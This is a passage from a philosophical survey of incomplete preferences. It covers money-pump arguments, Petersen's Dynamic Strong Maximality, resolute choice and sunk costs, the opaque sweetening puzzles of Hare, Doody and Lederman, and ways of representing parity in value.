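The rule can fail when the agent doesn't know what options it will have later. Suppose the agent leaves law at 25,000 for an orchestra, the orchestra closes without warning, and the only jobs left are law at 24,000 and law at 23,000. The rule forbids both. Thornley replies that the loss in such cases comes from the agent's ignorance and is no evidence of a fault in its preferences. This is a fair defence of gaps, but an agent that cannot foresee everything would need an exception to the rule.

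As stated, the rule depends only on the past, so it allows an agent to keep law at 25,000 and miss the raise to 26,000. Thornley later added a forward-looking counterpart, which says that the agent should not settle for an option if it will be able to reach one it strictly prefers. The agent must therefore make the first trade. After that it may take law at 26,000 or keep the clarinet, since it has no preference between them.

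### Choosing among whole plans

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Sami Petersen, 2023) combines the backward-looking and forward-looking requirements in one rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. The rule applies to plans, which specify what the agent will do at every later choice it might face.

The rule builds on one that Richard Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. An option is *maximal* if the agent strictly prefers no available alternative to it. Bradley's stricter test, Strong Maximality, first removes every option that is not maximal, then keeps removing options that the agent ranks equal to one already removed until none remain. The second step matters only if the agent's preferences are not fully transitive. Suppose an agent prefers law at 25,000 to law at 24,000 and ranks law at 24,000 equal to a teaching job, but does not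 rank the teaching job against law at 25,000. The teaching job is maximal, but Bradley's test removes it because the agent ranks it equal to law at 24,000, which the first step removed. Such preferences can still satisfy Suzumura consistency, the condition weaker than transitivity that van Hees and colleagues considered.

At each point of choice, an agent that follows Petersen's rule does two things:

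1. It keeps the plans that pass Bradley's test among those still available.
2. It drops any of these that was worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point, even if that other plan is no longer available.

When the later offer is a pay cut, the agent starts with three plans, which end in law at 25,000, the clarinet and law at 24,000. The third is worse than the first, so only the first two are acceptable. If the agent takes the clarinet, the first step at the second offer keeps both the clarinet and law at 24,000, since the agent prefers neither to the other. The second step then drops law at 24,000, because keeping law at 25,000 was a better plan. When the later offer is a raise, staying in law at 25,000 is worse than the plan that ends in law at 26,000, so the agent drops the plan to stay at the start and makes the first trade.

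Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if no forcing money pump works on it, and *opportunistic* if it also never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain when nothing forces it to. His theorems cover agents that differ in how they think about their own future choices. A *naive* agent picks the best plan it can see and assumes it can carry it out. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will do later and plans around that. A *resolute* agent adopts a plan and keeps to it, even if it later prefers something else.

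| Agent | When it knows what will follow each choice | When chance events intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Opportunistic | Its later choices fit its earlier ones, if the probability of an event does not depend on what it plans to do afterwards |
| Sophisticated | Opportunistic | Its later choices fit its earlier ones, without that condition |
| Resolute | Protected by construction | Protected by construction |

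The central theorem for naive agents is that a plan is acceptable now if and only if the rest of it will be acceptable at the next step. Such an agent can reach every outcome that was acceptable at the start, and no others. Petersen calls this unsurprising when the agent is certain of what will follow. The second step of the rule carries earlier comparisons forward, so a plan that was worse at the start cannot become acceptable once the better plan is no longer available.

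Gaps also create a difficulty for sophisticated agents, because backward induction requires them to predict their later choices, and they cannot predict which of two options they would choose when there is a gap between them. Petersen uses a procedure from Rabinowicz that splits the problem into separate cases. In the law example, one case supposes that the agent would keep the clarinet at the second offer, and another supposes that it would take law at 24,000. The agent solves each case and compares the results. Petersen proves that Bradley's test is not enough to protect an agent that reasons this way, although the full rule is. Two options can both be acceptable on a short menu when only one of them would be acceptable on a longer one. For example, the clarinet and law at 24,000 are both acceptable once law at 25,000 is no longer available.

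A resolute agent never carries out a plan that was inferior when it made its choice. The results for such agents therefore need little proof, and Petersen omits the formal derivation.

Petersen also proves that even a myopic agent escapes every forcing pump if it applies Bradley's test and its preferences satisfy Suzumura consistency. This does not fully answer Gustafsson, because the proof concerns pumps in which strict preferences compel each losing step, while the Precaution Money Pump also relies on the rule of precaution. A defender of gaps still has to explain what is wrong with that rule.

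The results for uncertainty assume that the agent's preferences stay the same and that it values a plan by averaging over the possible outcomes. Under these assumptions, the agent avoids bad plans but can still have bad luck. Suppose an agent with a law job at 25,000 can leave for the clarinet, after which a law firm is equally likely to offer it 24,000 or 30,000. The agent prefers this gamble to staying at 25,000, so it leaves, planning to accept whatever the firm offers. If the offer is 24,000, Petersen's rule allows the agent to accept, because the rule compares whole plans and this plan was a good one. Thornley's simple rule would mistakenly forbid the agent to accept, because it has turned down a better-paid law job.

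Wentworth suspected that such defences work only in small examples, which leave out most of the trades that might come up in the real world. Petersen replies that his theorems require no assumptions about the size or complexity of the agent's decision problem. His replies to other critics address the separate worry that an agent following the rule may come to act as if its preferences were complete.

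### Does a job already given up still matter?

At the second offer, the agent must refuse law at 24,000 only because it could once have kept law at 25,000. This conflicts with Gustafsson's principle of Decision-Tree Separability, under which the lost job is a sunk cost. He defends the principle by examining *resolute choice*, the general strategy of keeping to a plan one has adopted but would not otherwise follow. He distinguishes six versions.

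In the most demanding version, the agent keeps to its plan even when it prefers not to. Gustafsson objects that an agent's preferences should already reflect everything it cares about, so acting against them is irrational. In another version, the agent changes its preferences to fit the plan. But if it can escape the pump only by changing its preferences, that suggests something was wrong with the original ones. In a third, adopting a plan makes the agent unable to depart from it. Ordinary plans don't seem to do this, and the power to bind oneself would be an option that the original problem does not contain.

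Two other versions appeal to what the agent cares about. In the first, the agent has a second-order preference for being steadfast, but Gustafsson thinks this should count in the same way as its other preferences. In the second, the agent describes the outcomes in more detail, so that "law at 24,000 after giving up law at 25,000" differs from "law at 24,000", and it ranks only the former below the clarinet. Gustafsson answers that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about an opportunity that has gone. He acknowledges that this limits what an agent may rationally prefer, which a purely formal decision theory would not do.

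These objections have little force against Thornley's and Petersen's rules, which never require the agent to act against its preferences or to change them. The closest of the six versions to these rules is what Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, in which the agent follows its plan unless it prefers to do otherwise. He concedes that if rationality required this, both his argument for precaution and the money-pump argument for completeness would fail.

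Gustafsson replies that rationality does not require the agent to follow its plan. Suppose that an agent facing the four offers plans to refuse them all and reaches node 4, where it can keep law at 25,000 or take the clarinet with the long commute. When it made its plan, it had a reason not to aim for the long commute, because it could have had the same job with a short one. The short commute is no longer available, so Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in taking the long one. He also says that merely having adopted a plan gives an agent no reason to follow it. This second point does not apply to Thornley's rule, which appeals to the value of what the agent turned down and would hold even if the agent had never made a plan.

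David Ramsey Steele uses a half-built canal to show what is usually wrong with honouring sunk costs. Hillary has paid for half of the canal, and finishing it would cost more than it is worth. She would leave the half-canal alone if it were a natural feature, so her past spending should make no difference. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* applies this reasoning to Chang's drinks example. One person chose coffee over a more fragrant jasmine tea, and another was given the coffee. Both can now swap it for an ordinary jasmine. Anyone who thinks the first person has more reason to keep the coffee must explain why her lost opportunity matters when Hillary's lost money does not.

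Defenders of the rules reply that Hillary harms herself if she finishes the canal, because she rejects a better option that she still has. But the coffee drinker rejects nothing better when she keeps her coffee, since she does not prefer the ordinary jasmine. She uses the past only to settle a choice that her preferences leave open.

*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* accepts that she may do this but denies that she must. If finishing the canal and abandoning it were equally good, Hillary could let her past work decide, but she would not be irrational if she ignored it. The same is true of the coffee drinker, because any difference in how rational two choices are must come from how the current options compare. Gustafsson also distinguishes what rationality permits from what it requires. On his account, an agent can follow the Conservative Approach without violating Separability,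 and the two conflict only if rationality requires the agent to follow the approach.

*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* concludes that an agent that knowingly ends up worse off need not be any less rational than one that does not, which Gustafsson rejects. In the paper's main argument, two parents with the same preferences make choices for their child. The first chooses between A and B, and the second then decides whether to keep that choice or switch to a slightly worse version of the other option. If the first chooses A and the second switches, the child gets the worse version of B when it could have had B itself. Neither parent has made a mistake, because neither could have secured an outcome they preferred by changing only their own choice. The paper applies the same reasoning to one person choosing at two different times.

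If this is right, Separability does not support completeness, because losing money in the two-step pump would not show that anything was wrong with the agent. But the comparison assumes that a person is related to her later self as one parent is to the other. Two people may fail to coordinate without either being at fault. A single agent with stable preferences, full knowledge and a good memory less obviously has the same excuse.

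### Choosing and picking

In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley tries to explain how looking back could be more than an optional habit. He discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Brian Hedden. One box contains tickets for a safari, and another contains tickets for a scuba-diving holiday. On Monday, you put 50 dollars in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday, you choose a box. You have no preference between the holidays, and adding 50 dollars to either one would not give you a preference. If you put the money in the safari box and then choose scuba diving, you give up free money without going against your preferences on either day.

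Seamus Bradley rejects the usual assumption that you may choose any maximal option. He accepts that you may choose an *optimal* option, one that you rank at least as high as every alternative, but when you have a gap, the maximal options are not optimal. He borrows a distinction between *choosing* an option for a reason and *picking* one when reasons do not settle the matter, as a shopper picks one of several identical soup cans. Any way of picking will do between identical cans, but Bradley thinks that where there is a gap, some ways of picking are more rational than others, and that a good way takes account of earlier choices.

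On his view, putting the money in the safari box commits you to picking that box on Tuesday, even if you never consciously planned to. He compares this to making an assertion, which commits a speaker to its logical consequences whether or not the speaker has thought of them. He thinks the commitment should matter on Tuesday because you have to pick somehow, and a policy can be worth following even when a single occasion hardly matters. For example, you have good reason to exercise regularly even though you may have no strong reason to exercise this Tuesday.

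Seamus Bradley also answers Martin Peterson's objection that people may have no plan for a second offer they did not expect. Bradley doubts that an agent has to make its choices fit together when it doesn't know what is coming. Thornley's rule answers the objection more directly in the two-step pump, since the agent only has to remember that it gave up law at 25,000.

Adam Elga raises a harder objection. Suppose two clarinettists are each offered law at 24,000. One left law at 25,000 to play the clarinet, and the other has never been a lawyer. If agents must take their past choices into account, the first must refuse the offer while the second may accept it, even though they have the same options and preferences. Defenders could reply that the two clarinettists face different outcomes, but Seamus Bradley finds this reply weak because the outcomes differ only in their past. He says instead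 that Separability applies to choosing but not to picking.

Each side risks assuming what it needs to prove here. Gustafsson needs Separability to hold even when an agent's preferences leave a choice open. The comparison with sunk costs is a good reason to accept it in cases like Hillary's, where honouring the past means taking a worse option, but not in the clarinettist's case, where she can honour the past without giving up anything she prefers. If that comparison is the only support for Separability in her case, it begs the question. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* offers stronger support with the principle that any rational difference must come from a comparison of the current options, but someone who distinguishes picking from choosing will deny that principle.

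Seamus Bradley must assume that giving up free money is irrational and that the mistake lies in the last step. He recommends his rule for choosing mainly because agents who follow it never lose out in such cases. Complete preferences give the same protection, so this reason makes the rule sensible for an agent that already has gaps in its preferences. It leaves open the disputed question of whether a rational agent may have such gaps.

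Thornley can avoid most of this dispute because he asks what advanced AI systems will do, rather than what rationality requires. He wants to know whether the threat of exploitation would push such a system towards complete preferences. A system that habitually follows his rule is safe from these pumps, whether or not it would be irrational to break the habit. Someone who wants to show that gaps are rational has more to prove, because as long as the last, losing trade counts as permissible, Gustafsson can still argue that the agent should not have made the first trade.

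## What should the agent choose when it does not know which option it will get?

A gap can cause trouble in a single choice, even without an exploiter or a sequence of trades, if the agent doesn't know which job it will get. Suppose one sealed envelope holds a contract for the law job at 25,000 euros and another holds a contract for the clarinet job, with a fair coin flip determining which is which. Someone then adds a grant of 1,000 euros a year to one envelope while the agent watches. The agent may take either envelope.

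| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetened envelope | Clarinet with the grant | Law at 26,000 |
| Plain envelope | Law at 25,000 | Clarinet |

The agent has no preference between the clarinet job, with or without the grant, and law at either salary. Must it take the sweetened envelope? Caspar Hare (2010) raised this question in *Take the sugar*, using an example with two opaque boxes and a dollar. Philosophers now call it the puzzle of *opaque sweetening*.

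### Every complete ordering takes the money

An agent with complete preferences would normally maximise *expected utility*, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Let the law job at 25,000 be worth x to the agent and the clarinet job be worth y. The grant adds r to the value of the law job and s to the value of the clarinet job. Both r and s are positive because the agent values money.

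- Sweetened envelope: ½(x + r) + ½(y + s)
- Plain envelope: ½x + ½y

The sweetened envelope is worth ½(r + s) more on average than the plain one, whatever x and y are. For example, suppose each extra euro counts equally and the clarinet is worth the same to the agent as a law salary of €15,000. The plain envelope is then worth €20,000 on average and the sweetened one €21,000. If the clarinet is instead worth the same as a law salary of €35,000, the averages are €30,000 and €31,000.

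Hare turns this agreement into a rule, called *prospectism*, for agents with gaps in their preferences. A choice is permissible if and only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one complete ordering that keeps all the agent's existing preferences. No such ordering favours the plain envelope, so the agent must take the sweetened one. If the agent can see the contracts and is choosing between law at 26,000 and the clarinet, some orderings favour law and others favour the clarinet, so it may take either.

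That freedom leaves a prospectist open to the two-step money pump. Kaivanto (2016), in *Ensemble Prospectism*, proposes to remove that freedom by treating each ordering as a vote. Three strict rankings of law at 26,000, law at 25,000 and the clarinet are consistent with preferring higher pay. Law at 26,000 comes first in two of them, so it wins. But the result depends on which options are included. If we add a clarinet job with a longer commute, there are six possible rankings, and law at 26,000 and the original clarinet job each come first in three.

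### The case for leaving the money

The agent can imagine opening both envelopes. If the coin fell heads, the sweetened envelope would contain the clarinet with the grant, and the other would contain law at 25,000. If it fell tails, the sweetened envelope would contain law at 26,000, and the other would contain the clarinet without the grant. The agent would have no preference in either case. It therefore knows before opening the envelopes that it does not prefer what is in the sweetened one, which suggests that it need not choose that envelope.

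Hare thinks this reasoning is powerful and bases a second rule on it, *deferentialism*, under which the agent may defer to the preferences it would have if it knew everything. He still leans towards prospectism, because the grant is a reason to take the sweetened envelope, and every reason the agent knows of for taking the plain one is equally a reason for taking the sweetened one. He also compares the puzzle with a simpler case, in which a coin decides which contract goes into a single envelope and the agent may take that envelope with or without the grant. The agent should clearly take the grant. The possible outcomes and their probabilities are the same in both cases, so if nothing else matters, the agent must also take the sweetened envelope when there are two.

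Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, think it matters how the outcomes compare in each state of the world. They defend *Competitiveness*, the principle that an action is permissible if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. They restrict it to cases where the agent's choice does not affect the probabilities of the states. Both envelopes pass this test, so the agent may take either.

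They point out that with a single envelope, the agent gets the same job whether or not it takes the grant, so taking the grant is better on both heads and tails. That reasoning works at any odds. With two envelopes, what prospectism permits depends on the odds. Suppose a die makes the plain envelope five times as likely to hold the law contract as the clarinet contract. An agent with a point of indifference at 15,000 would now take the plain envelope, and one with a point at 35,000 would take the sweetened one, so prospectism permits both. Bales and colleagues find it surprising that the duty to take the money should disappear when the odds change. A prospectist can reply that the agent now has a real choice to make, since one envelope probably leads to law and the other to music.

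Their reply to the argument from reasons is more successful. They describe someone who has lost everything in a fire and may take one of two boxes from a charity. One box holds a voucher for a shop that sells suits, the other holds a voucher for a shop that sells casual clothes, and a coin toss decided which voucher went in which box. The right-hand box also contains a dollar. If the coin landed heads, the casual voucher is in the left-hand box and both boxes also contain a suit. The best result for this person, by far, is to get both a suit and casual clothes, and only the left-hand box can provide that. Yet if we list the reasons separately, the right-hand box offers the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, plus a dollar. So reasons for whole outcomes do not always break down into reasons for their parts. This undermines one argument for prospectism but does not refute the rule itself,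 because prospectism evaluates whole outcomes.

Schoenfield (2014) raises a more general objection in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*. She imagines a donor who must drive either east or west to deliver money to a charity. One road leads to a meals programme and the other to a school arts programme. The two programmes are on a par, but the donor has forgotten which road leads to which. A traveller with a heavy suitcase is walking east and could use a lift. On every admissible way of assigning values to the outcomes, driving east has the higher expected value. Schoenfield rejects the principle that the donor must therefore drive east, which she calls *Unanimity*.

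Schoenfield's reason is a constraint she calls *Link*. You must choose an option if you are certain that it will bring about more value than the other, but you are not required to choose either if you are certain that neither will. The donor is certain that neither will, since helping the traveller is too small a good to make one outcome better than the other. Schoenfield argues that expected value is worth pursuing only as a means to value. She accuses a theory that requires the donor to drive east of an "expected-value fetish", because the donor knows that driving east will not bring about a better outcome.

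Many people feel that the donor should drive east anyway. Schoenfield suggests that driving west may show a character flaw without being impermissible. She also thinks the feeling comes from ordinary cases, in which one outcome may turn out to be better than the other or exactly as good. In those cases, her constraint allows us to require the sweetened option. In her view, treating hard cases as vague would not help, because the donor would then be definitely obligated to drive east while knowing that neither outcome is definitely better.

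### What the state-by-state rules cost

In *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), Ralf Bader defends choosing the sweetened envelope without calculating expected values. He argues that agents with gaps in their preferences should still respect *stochastic dominance*. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every possible outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as preferred as that outcome, and for some outcome a higher chance. Both envelopes give an even chance of a law job paying at least 25,000 and an even chance of the clarinet job, but only the sweetened one gives any chance of 26,000 or of the grant. Anyone who permits choosing the plain envelope must therefore give up a principle found in almost every theory of choice under risk.

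Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply to the arguments for the plain envelope. They use two bets on a coin to argue against deferring to a better-informed self. In our terms, one bet gives law at 26,000 on heads and 25,000 on tails, and the other does the reverse. The agent should be indifferent between the bets now, even though it knows it will not be indifferent after seeing the coin. So an agent should not always adopt the attitudes it knows its informed self would have, and a defender of deference has to explain why the agent should still defer when its informed self would lack a preference.

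They accept Schoenfield's starting point, that decision theory should serve our concern for final outcomes, but they also look at the considerations behind the agent's preferences among those outcomes. Suppose the agent cares about music and money. Each envelope gives it an even chance of a life in music, so music favours neither envelope, while money favours the sweetened one. They say that ignoring this because the agent prefers neither final outcome overall is a fetish for overall rankings.

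They also show that a stronger form of the state-by-state approach leads to cyclic preferences. Suppose the agent must prefer any gamble that is better in one state and not worse in any other, and consider three gambles over three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Law at 26,000 | Clarinet | Law at 25,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Law at 25,000 | Law at 26,000 | Clarinet |
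| Gamble 3 | Clarinet | Law at 25,000 | Law at 26,000 |

In State 1, the agent prefers the outcome of Gamble 1 to that of Gamble 2, and in the other two states it has a gap between their outcomes. The same pattern holds between Gamble 2 and Gamble 3, and between Gamble 3 and Gamble 1. Bales and colleagues endorse a principle of this kind, *Strong Competitiveness*, as well as the weaker Competitiveness. The cycle is not a problem for Competitiveness, which only grants permissions.

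Francis and Gustafsson oppose the weaker principle with an argument for taking the sweetened envelope. The argument assumes transitivity and the *Sure-Thing Principle*, on which an agent comparing two gambles should ignore states in which both have the same outcome.

1. Take a job that is worse than both law and the clarinet in every respect. An agent offered law on heads and the bad job on tails should be indifferent to swapping the two sides of the coin. The same holds for the clarinet and the bad job. No gap is involved in either case.
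2. Given the two assumptions, this kind of indifference carries over from one pair to the next. The agent should therefore also be indifferent to swapping law and the clarinet.
3. So it should be indifferent between the plain envelope and its mirror image, which holds the clarinet on heads and law on tails.
4. The sweetened envelope is better than that mirror image on heads and on tails, because it holds the same job with the grant. By transitivity, the agent must prefer it to the plain envelope.

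A defender of the plain envelope has to either reject one of these assumptions or refuse to swap outcomes even in the first step, where every comparison is easy.

Repeating the choice creates a further difficulty. Suppose the prizes are holiday vouchers, and the agent chooses between a plain and a sweetened envelope twice, with a new coin toss each time. If the tosses differ, both pairs of envelopes give the same two vouchers, but the sweetened pair also gives extra money. If the tosses match, the plain pair gives two vouchers of one kind and the sweetened pair gives two of the other, and we can suppose that the agent has no preference between these outcomes. Taking both sweetened envelopes is therefore never worse than taking both plain ones, and is better half the time. A state-by-state rule permits the plain envelope in each round, but it is hard to explain under this rule why the agent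 may take the plain one in both.

### Doody's impossibility result

In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody suspects that the two sides start from incompatible ideas about whether states of the world matter, so he looks for a contradiction among principles that both might accept. His proof uses vouchers for a skiing holiday and a beach holiday, which an agent can own together and value independently. The agent, who values money linearly and is neutral about risk, prefers neither voucher to the other, even when one comes with an extra 20 dollars.

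Three of Doody's conditions are parts of transitivity: the transitivity of preference, the transitivity of indifference, and van Hees and colleagues' condition for sweetenings. The *Weak Dominance Principle* requires the agent to prefer an option that is at least as good in every state and better in some. The other two conditions are new:

- *Never Worse, Likely Better*: if one option is never worse than another and has a more than even chance of being better, the agent is not required to prefer the other.
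- *Orthogonal Equipoise*: if the agent has no gap between two options' outcomes in any state, and the possible gains and losses balance when weighted by their probabilities, it should be indifferent.

The agent then considers four options, which depend on a coin and a six-sided die.

| Option | Heads, 1 | Heads, 2–6 | Tails, 1 | Tails, 2–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the sweetened box | Ski + $17.50 | Ski + $17.50 | Beach + $17.50 | Beach + $17.50 |
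| Plain box and $17 | Beach + $17 | Beach + $17 | Ski + $17 | Ski + $17 |
| Plain box and a lottery ticket | Beach | Beach + $20.25 | Ski | Ski + $20.25 |
| Let the die decide | Beach | Ski + $20 | Ski | Beach + $20 |

The agent must prefer each option to the one below it. Paying for the sweetened box beats taking the plain box and 17 dollars because Orthogonal Equipoise allows the agent to move one voucher at a time between heads and tails. At each step the agent compares, say, a beach voucher with a beach voucher and a ski voucher, so no gap arises. Once both vouchers have moved, the boxes hold the same holidays in the same states and differ only by 50 cents. The 17 dollars beats the lottery ticket, which is worth 16.875 dollars on average. The ticket beats letting the die decide because the same moves match up the holidays and leave the ticket with the larger prize.

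By transitivity, the agent must prefer paying for the sweetened box to letting the die decide. But if the die shows anything from 2 to 6, letting it decide brings the same holiday and 2.50 dollars more. If the die shows 1, letting it decide brings the other holiday, and the agent has no preference. Letting the die decide is therefore never worse and is better five times out of six, so the agent's preference for paying violates Never Worse, Likely Better.

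Doody sees two promising responses. Prospectists can reject Never Worse, Likely Better, though he thinks they should explain why it seems right. He thinks those who favour state-by-state rules should give up transitivity. The prospectist's response looks easier to accept. Both options give an even chance of each holiday, but paying brings 17.50 dollars for certain while the die brings 16.67 on average, so someone who cares about holidays and money has a plain reason to pay.

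### Lederman's Hard Game

So far, rearranging the outcomes has shown why the sweetened option is attractive. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, found a puzzle in which no rearrangement helps. Mira collects marbles and matchsticks. She values each extra marble as much as the last, treats matchsticks the same way, and neither likes nor dislikes risk, but she has no precise rate of exchange between them. She has no preference between keeping what she has and giving up two of either item for four of the other. In the *Hard Game*, she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles if a coin lands heads, and gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks if it lands tails. The puzzle is whether she should prefer the game to keeping what she has.

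On average, Mira would gain one marble and one matchstick from the game, which she would like, but she prefers neither possible result to what she has now. According to *Negative Dominance*, an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. By that rule, she should not prefer playing the game to keeping what she has.

Lederman derives a conflict from two other conditions. *Unidimensional Expectations* requires Mira to be indifferent between a gamble and its average when only marbles or only matchsticks are at stake. *Independence* requires that she weakly prefer one gamble to another if and only if she still does after each is mixed, in the same proportion, with any third gamble. In the proof below, each pair gives matchsticks first and marbles second.

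1. Mira is indifferent between what she has and an even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks. The same is true for marbles.
2. By Independence, she is indifferent between what she has and an equal chance of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
3. Now improve (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). She must prefer the improved gamble to what she has.
4. In the improved gamble, (−4, 4) and (0, 4) differ only in matchsticks and average (−2, 4). Likewise, (4, −4) and (4, 0) differ only in marbles and average (4, −2). By Independence, she is indifferent between the improved gamble and the Hard Game.
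5. So she must prefer the Hard Game to what she has, which contradicts Negative Dominance.

In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023), a more formal treatment, the conflict arises only if the agent can't rank either of two options against a third but can rank a mixture of their quantities against it. Mira fits this pattern because she can't rank either trade against what she has, but would prefer one more of each good to what she has. Her attitude to the two goods is roughly symmetrical, and it would be odd if rationality ruled that out.

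Some people who agree about the envelopes disagree about the Hard Game. Anyone who permits the plain envelope on state-by-state grounds must also let Mira refuse the game. But Lederman shows that, startlingly, deferentialism also implies that Mira may refuse an even chance of winning a hundred matchsticks or losing one. Deferentialism lets her use a different complete ordering for each side of the coin, so she can give matchsticks almost no weight if she wins and a great deal if she loses.

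Those who take the sweetened envelope still have to choose between Independence and Negative Dominance. Lederman proves that one can consistently accept Negative Dominance, accept stochastic dominance, and value gambles at their average when the agent can rank all their prizes. Under the resulting theory, which rejects Independence, an agent can take the sweetened envelope without having to prefer the Hard Game. Lederman has doubts about this theory, but he is also uneasy about requiring Mira to prefer a gamble when she prefers none of its prizes.

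Francis and Gustafsson make that requirement easier to accept. Suppose one job offers 160,000 dollars a year and 35 days of holiday. The alternative is a coin toss between a job with 100,000 dollars and 55 days and a job with 200,000 dollars and 5 days, which averages 150,000 dollars and 30 days. Someone who values pay and holidays linearly would presumably prefer the certain job, since it offers more pay and more holiday than the coin toss does on average, even if they could not rank it against either job in the toss. This preference violates Negative Dominance but has an ordinary explanation, and Mira can explain a preference for the Hard Game in the same way.

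### A reason to complete, or to choose the right rule?

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) present a related conflict as an argument that all outcomes are comparable. Suppose that a coin decides the careers of two people, Anna and Ben, and that a lawyer's life and a clarinettist's life are incomparable. In the first lottery, Anna becomes a lawyer and Ben a clarinettist on heads, and the reverse happens on tails. In the second, both become lawyers on heads, with slightly better pay for Anna, and both become clarinettists on tails. The second lottery gives Anna a better prospect and Ben the same one, so it seems better overall. But suppose that the incomparability between the lives carries over to the outcomes that contain them, and that Anna's small raise doesn't remove it. Then neither outcome of the second lottery is better than either outcome of the first, so by Negative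 Dominance the second lottery is not better.

Spears takes the argument to count against incompleteness, Lederman rejects Negative Dominance, and Tarsney rejects the principle that a lottery is better overall if it gives some people better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. Together they show that this principle conflicts with Negative Dominance in some cases with infinitely many possible outcomes, even if all the outcomes are comparable. At least one of the two principles therefore needs restricting even without incompleteness, which weakens the case against incompleteness.

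Complete preferences do have a theoretical advantage. An agent that maximises expected utility with a complete ordering can satisfy all of Doody's conditions and all of Lederman's, which an agent with gaps in its preferences cannot do. Someone who is sure that rationality requires both Independence and Negative Dominance, and that preferences like Mira's would otherwise be permissible, has an argument for completeness that doesn't depend on exploitation.

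But completing its preferences would not change what a prospectist agent does in any of these puzzles. It already takes the sweetened envelope, pays for the sweetened box and plays the Hard Game, because every admissible complete ordering recommends those choices. It also loses nothing by them that a complete ordering would have saved. The only principles it gives up treat a gap in preferences as a reason for neutrality, and there are good independent grounds to doubt them. Doody considers the advice that an agent should resolve its ambivalence instead of looking for a rule, and thinks that following it would mean giving up too early. For an idealised agent, opaque sweetening is mainly a reason to choose the right rule for gaps.

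Schoenfield's constraint is also compatible with complete preferences. When the outcomes are on a par in value, it permits the agent to take either envelope. An agent with a complete ordering could therefore always take the sweetened envelope, while accepting that the job inside is no better than the job in the other.

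## Can options be on a par in value while the agent's own preferences are complete?

An agent can rank law above the clarinet and still accept that law is not the better career, as long as preferring an option is not the same as judging it better. The philosopher Joshua Gert's account of how preference relates to value allows for this. On his account, one option is better than another if rationality requires you to prefer it, and two options are equally good if rationality requires you to be indifferent. If rationality permits you to prefer either one, then neither is better and they are not equally good, as in cases of parity.

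Franz Brentano wrote in 1889 that to call one good better than another is to say that it is correct to prefer the first, and A. C. Ewing and Thomas Scanlon later defended similar accounts of value. Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, credits Gert with making room for parity by distinguishing the preferences that rationality requires from those it merely permits. On this view, two people can know the same facts about law and music, apply the same standards, and choose different careers without either making a mistake.

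### Why ranges of preference do not work

Gert made the idea precise by supposing that we can measure how strongly someone prefers an option and giving each option a range of permissible strengths. Suppose the range is 10 to 15 for law at 25,000 and 5 to 30 for the clarinet. You may then prefer law, with strengths of 14 for law and 8 for the clarinet, or prefer the clarinet, with strengths of 11 for law and 25 for the clarinet. Under Gert's *Range Rule*, one option is better than another only if the weakest permissible preference for it is stronger than the strongest permissible preference for the other. If law at 26,000 has a range of 16 to 20, it is better than law at 25,000 but not better than the clarinet, as in the small-improvement argument.

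A contradiction arises when we sweeten the clarinet career as well. Suppose a clarinet career with a grant of 1,000 euros a year is better than one without, but still not better than law at 25,000. By the Range Rule, its range must start above 30. The range for law at 25,000 only reaches 15, so the rule makes the clarinet with the grant better than law, contrary to our assumption. Changing the numbers does not help, because the sweetened version of whichever plain career has the higher top must start above that top, and so above the top of the other career too. Rabinowicz, who learned this point from Sven Danielsson, concludes that intervals cannot represent values.

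Letting the ranges overlap would be more natural, but it would allow an agent to prefer less money. If the range for law at 25,000 runs from 10 to 30, a small raise should move it to something like 11 to 31. An agent could then favour the better-paid job with strength 12 and the worse-paid one with strength 28. To forbid this, we have to say which strengths may go together, and a separate range for each option cannot do that.

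Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, shows that, under reasonable assumptions, only one interval rule leaves room for parity. Under this rule, one option is better than another if each end of its range is at least as high as the corresponding end of the other range and the ranges are not identical. Two options are on a par if one range extends past the other in both directions. She then argues against the rule with an example. Suppose apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par in taste, and a blend of any two is better than either ingredient but not better than the third juice. Under the rule, the three juices' ranges must sit one inside another. A blend of the juices with the widest and narrowest ranges is better than both, so its top must be at least as high as the top of the widest range, and its bottom at least as high as the bottom of the narrowest. That makes the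 blend better than the third juice too, so the rule excludes a pattern of tastes that seems possible.

### Sets of whole orderings

Rabinowicz replaces the ranges with a set of preference orderings, each of which ranks all the options together. The set contains every ordering that a rational person familiar with the options may have. He then defines the relations of value as follows:

- x is *better* than y if x is above y in every permissible ordering.
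- x and y are *equally good* if they are level in every permissible ordering.
- x and y are *on a par* if x is above y in some permissible orderings and below it in others.
- x and y are *incomparable* if every permissible ordering has a gap between them.

Suppose that rationality permits exactly two orderings of three careers.

| | Ordering 1 | Ordering 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Law at 26,000 | Clarinet |
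| Middle | Law at 25,000 | Law at 26,000 |
| Bottom | Clarinet | Law at 25,000 |

Both orderings are complete and transitive. Both rank law at 26,000 above law at 25,000, so the higher-paid job is better. One ordering ranks the clarinet above both law jobs and the other ranks it below both, so the clarinet is on a par with each of them. The raise improves the law job without making it better than the clarinet, even though neither agent's preferences have a gap. The contradiction between parity and a complete ordering depended on an agent with no preference between the clarinet and law at either salary, and neither ordering describes such an agent.

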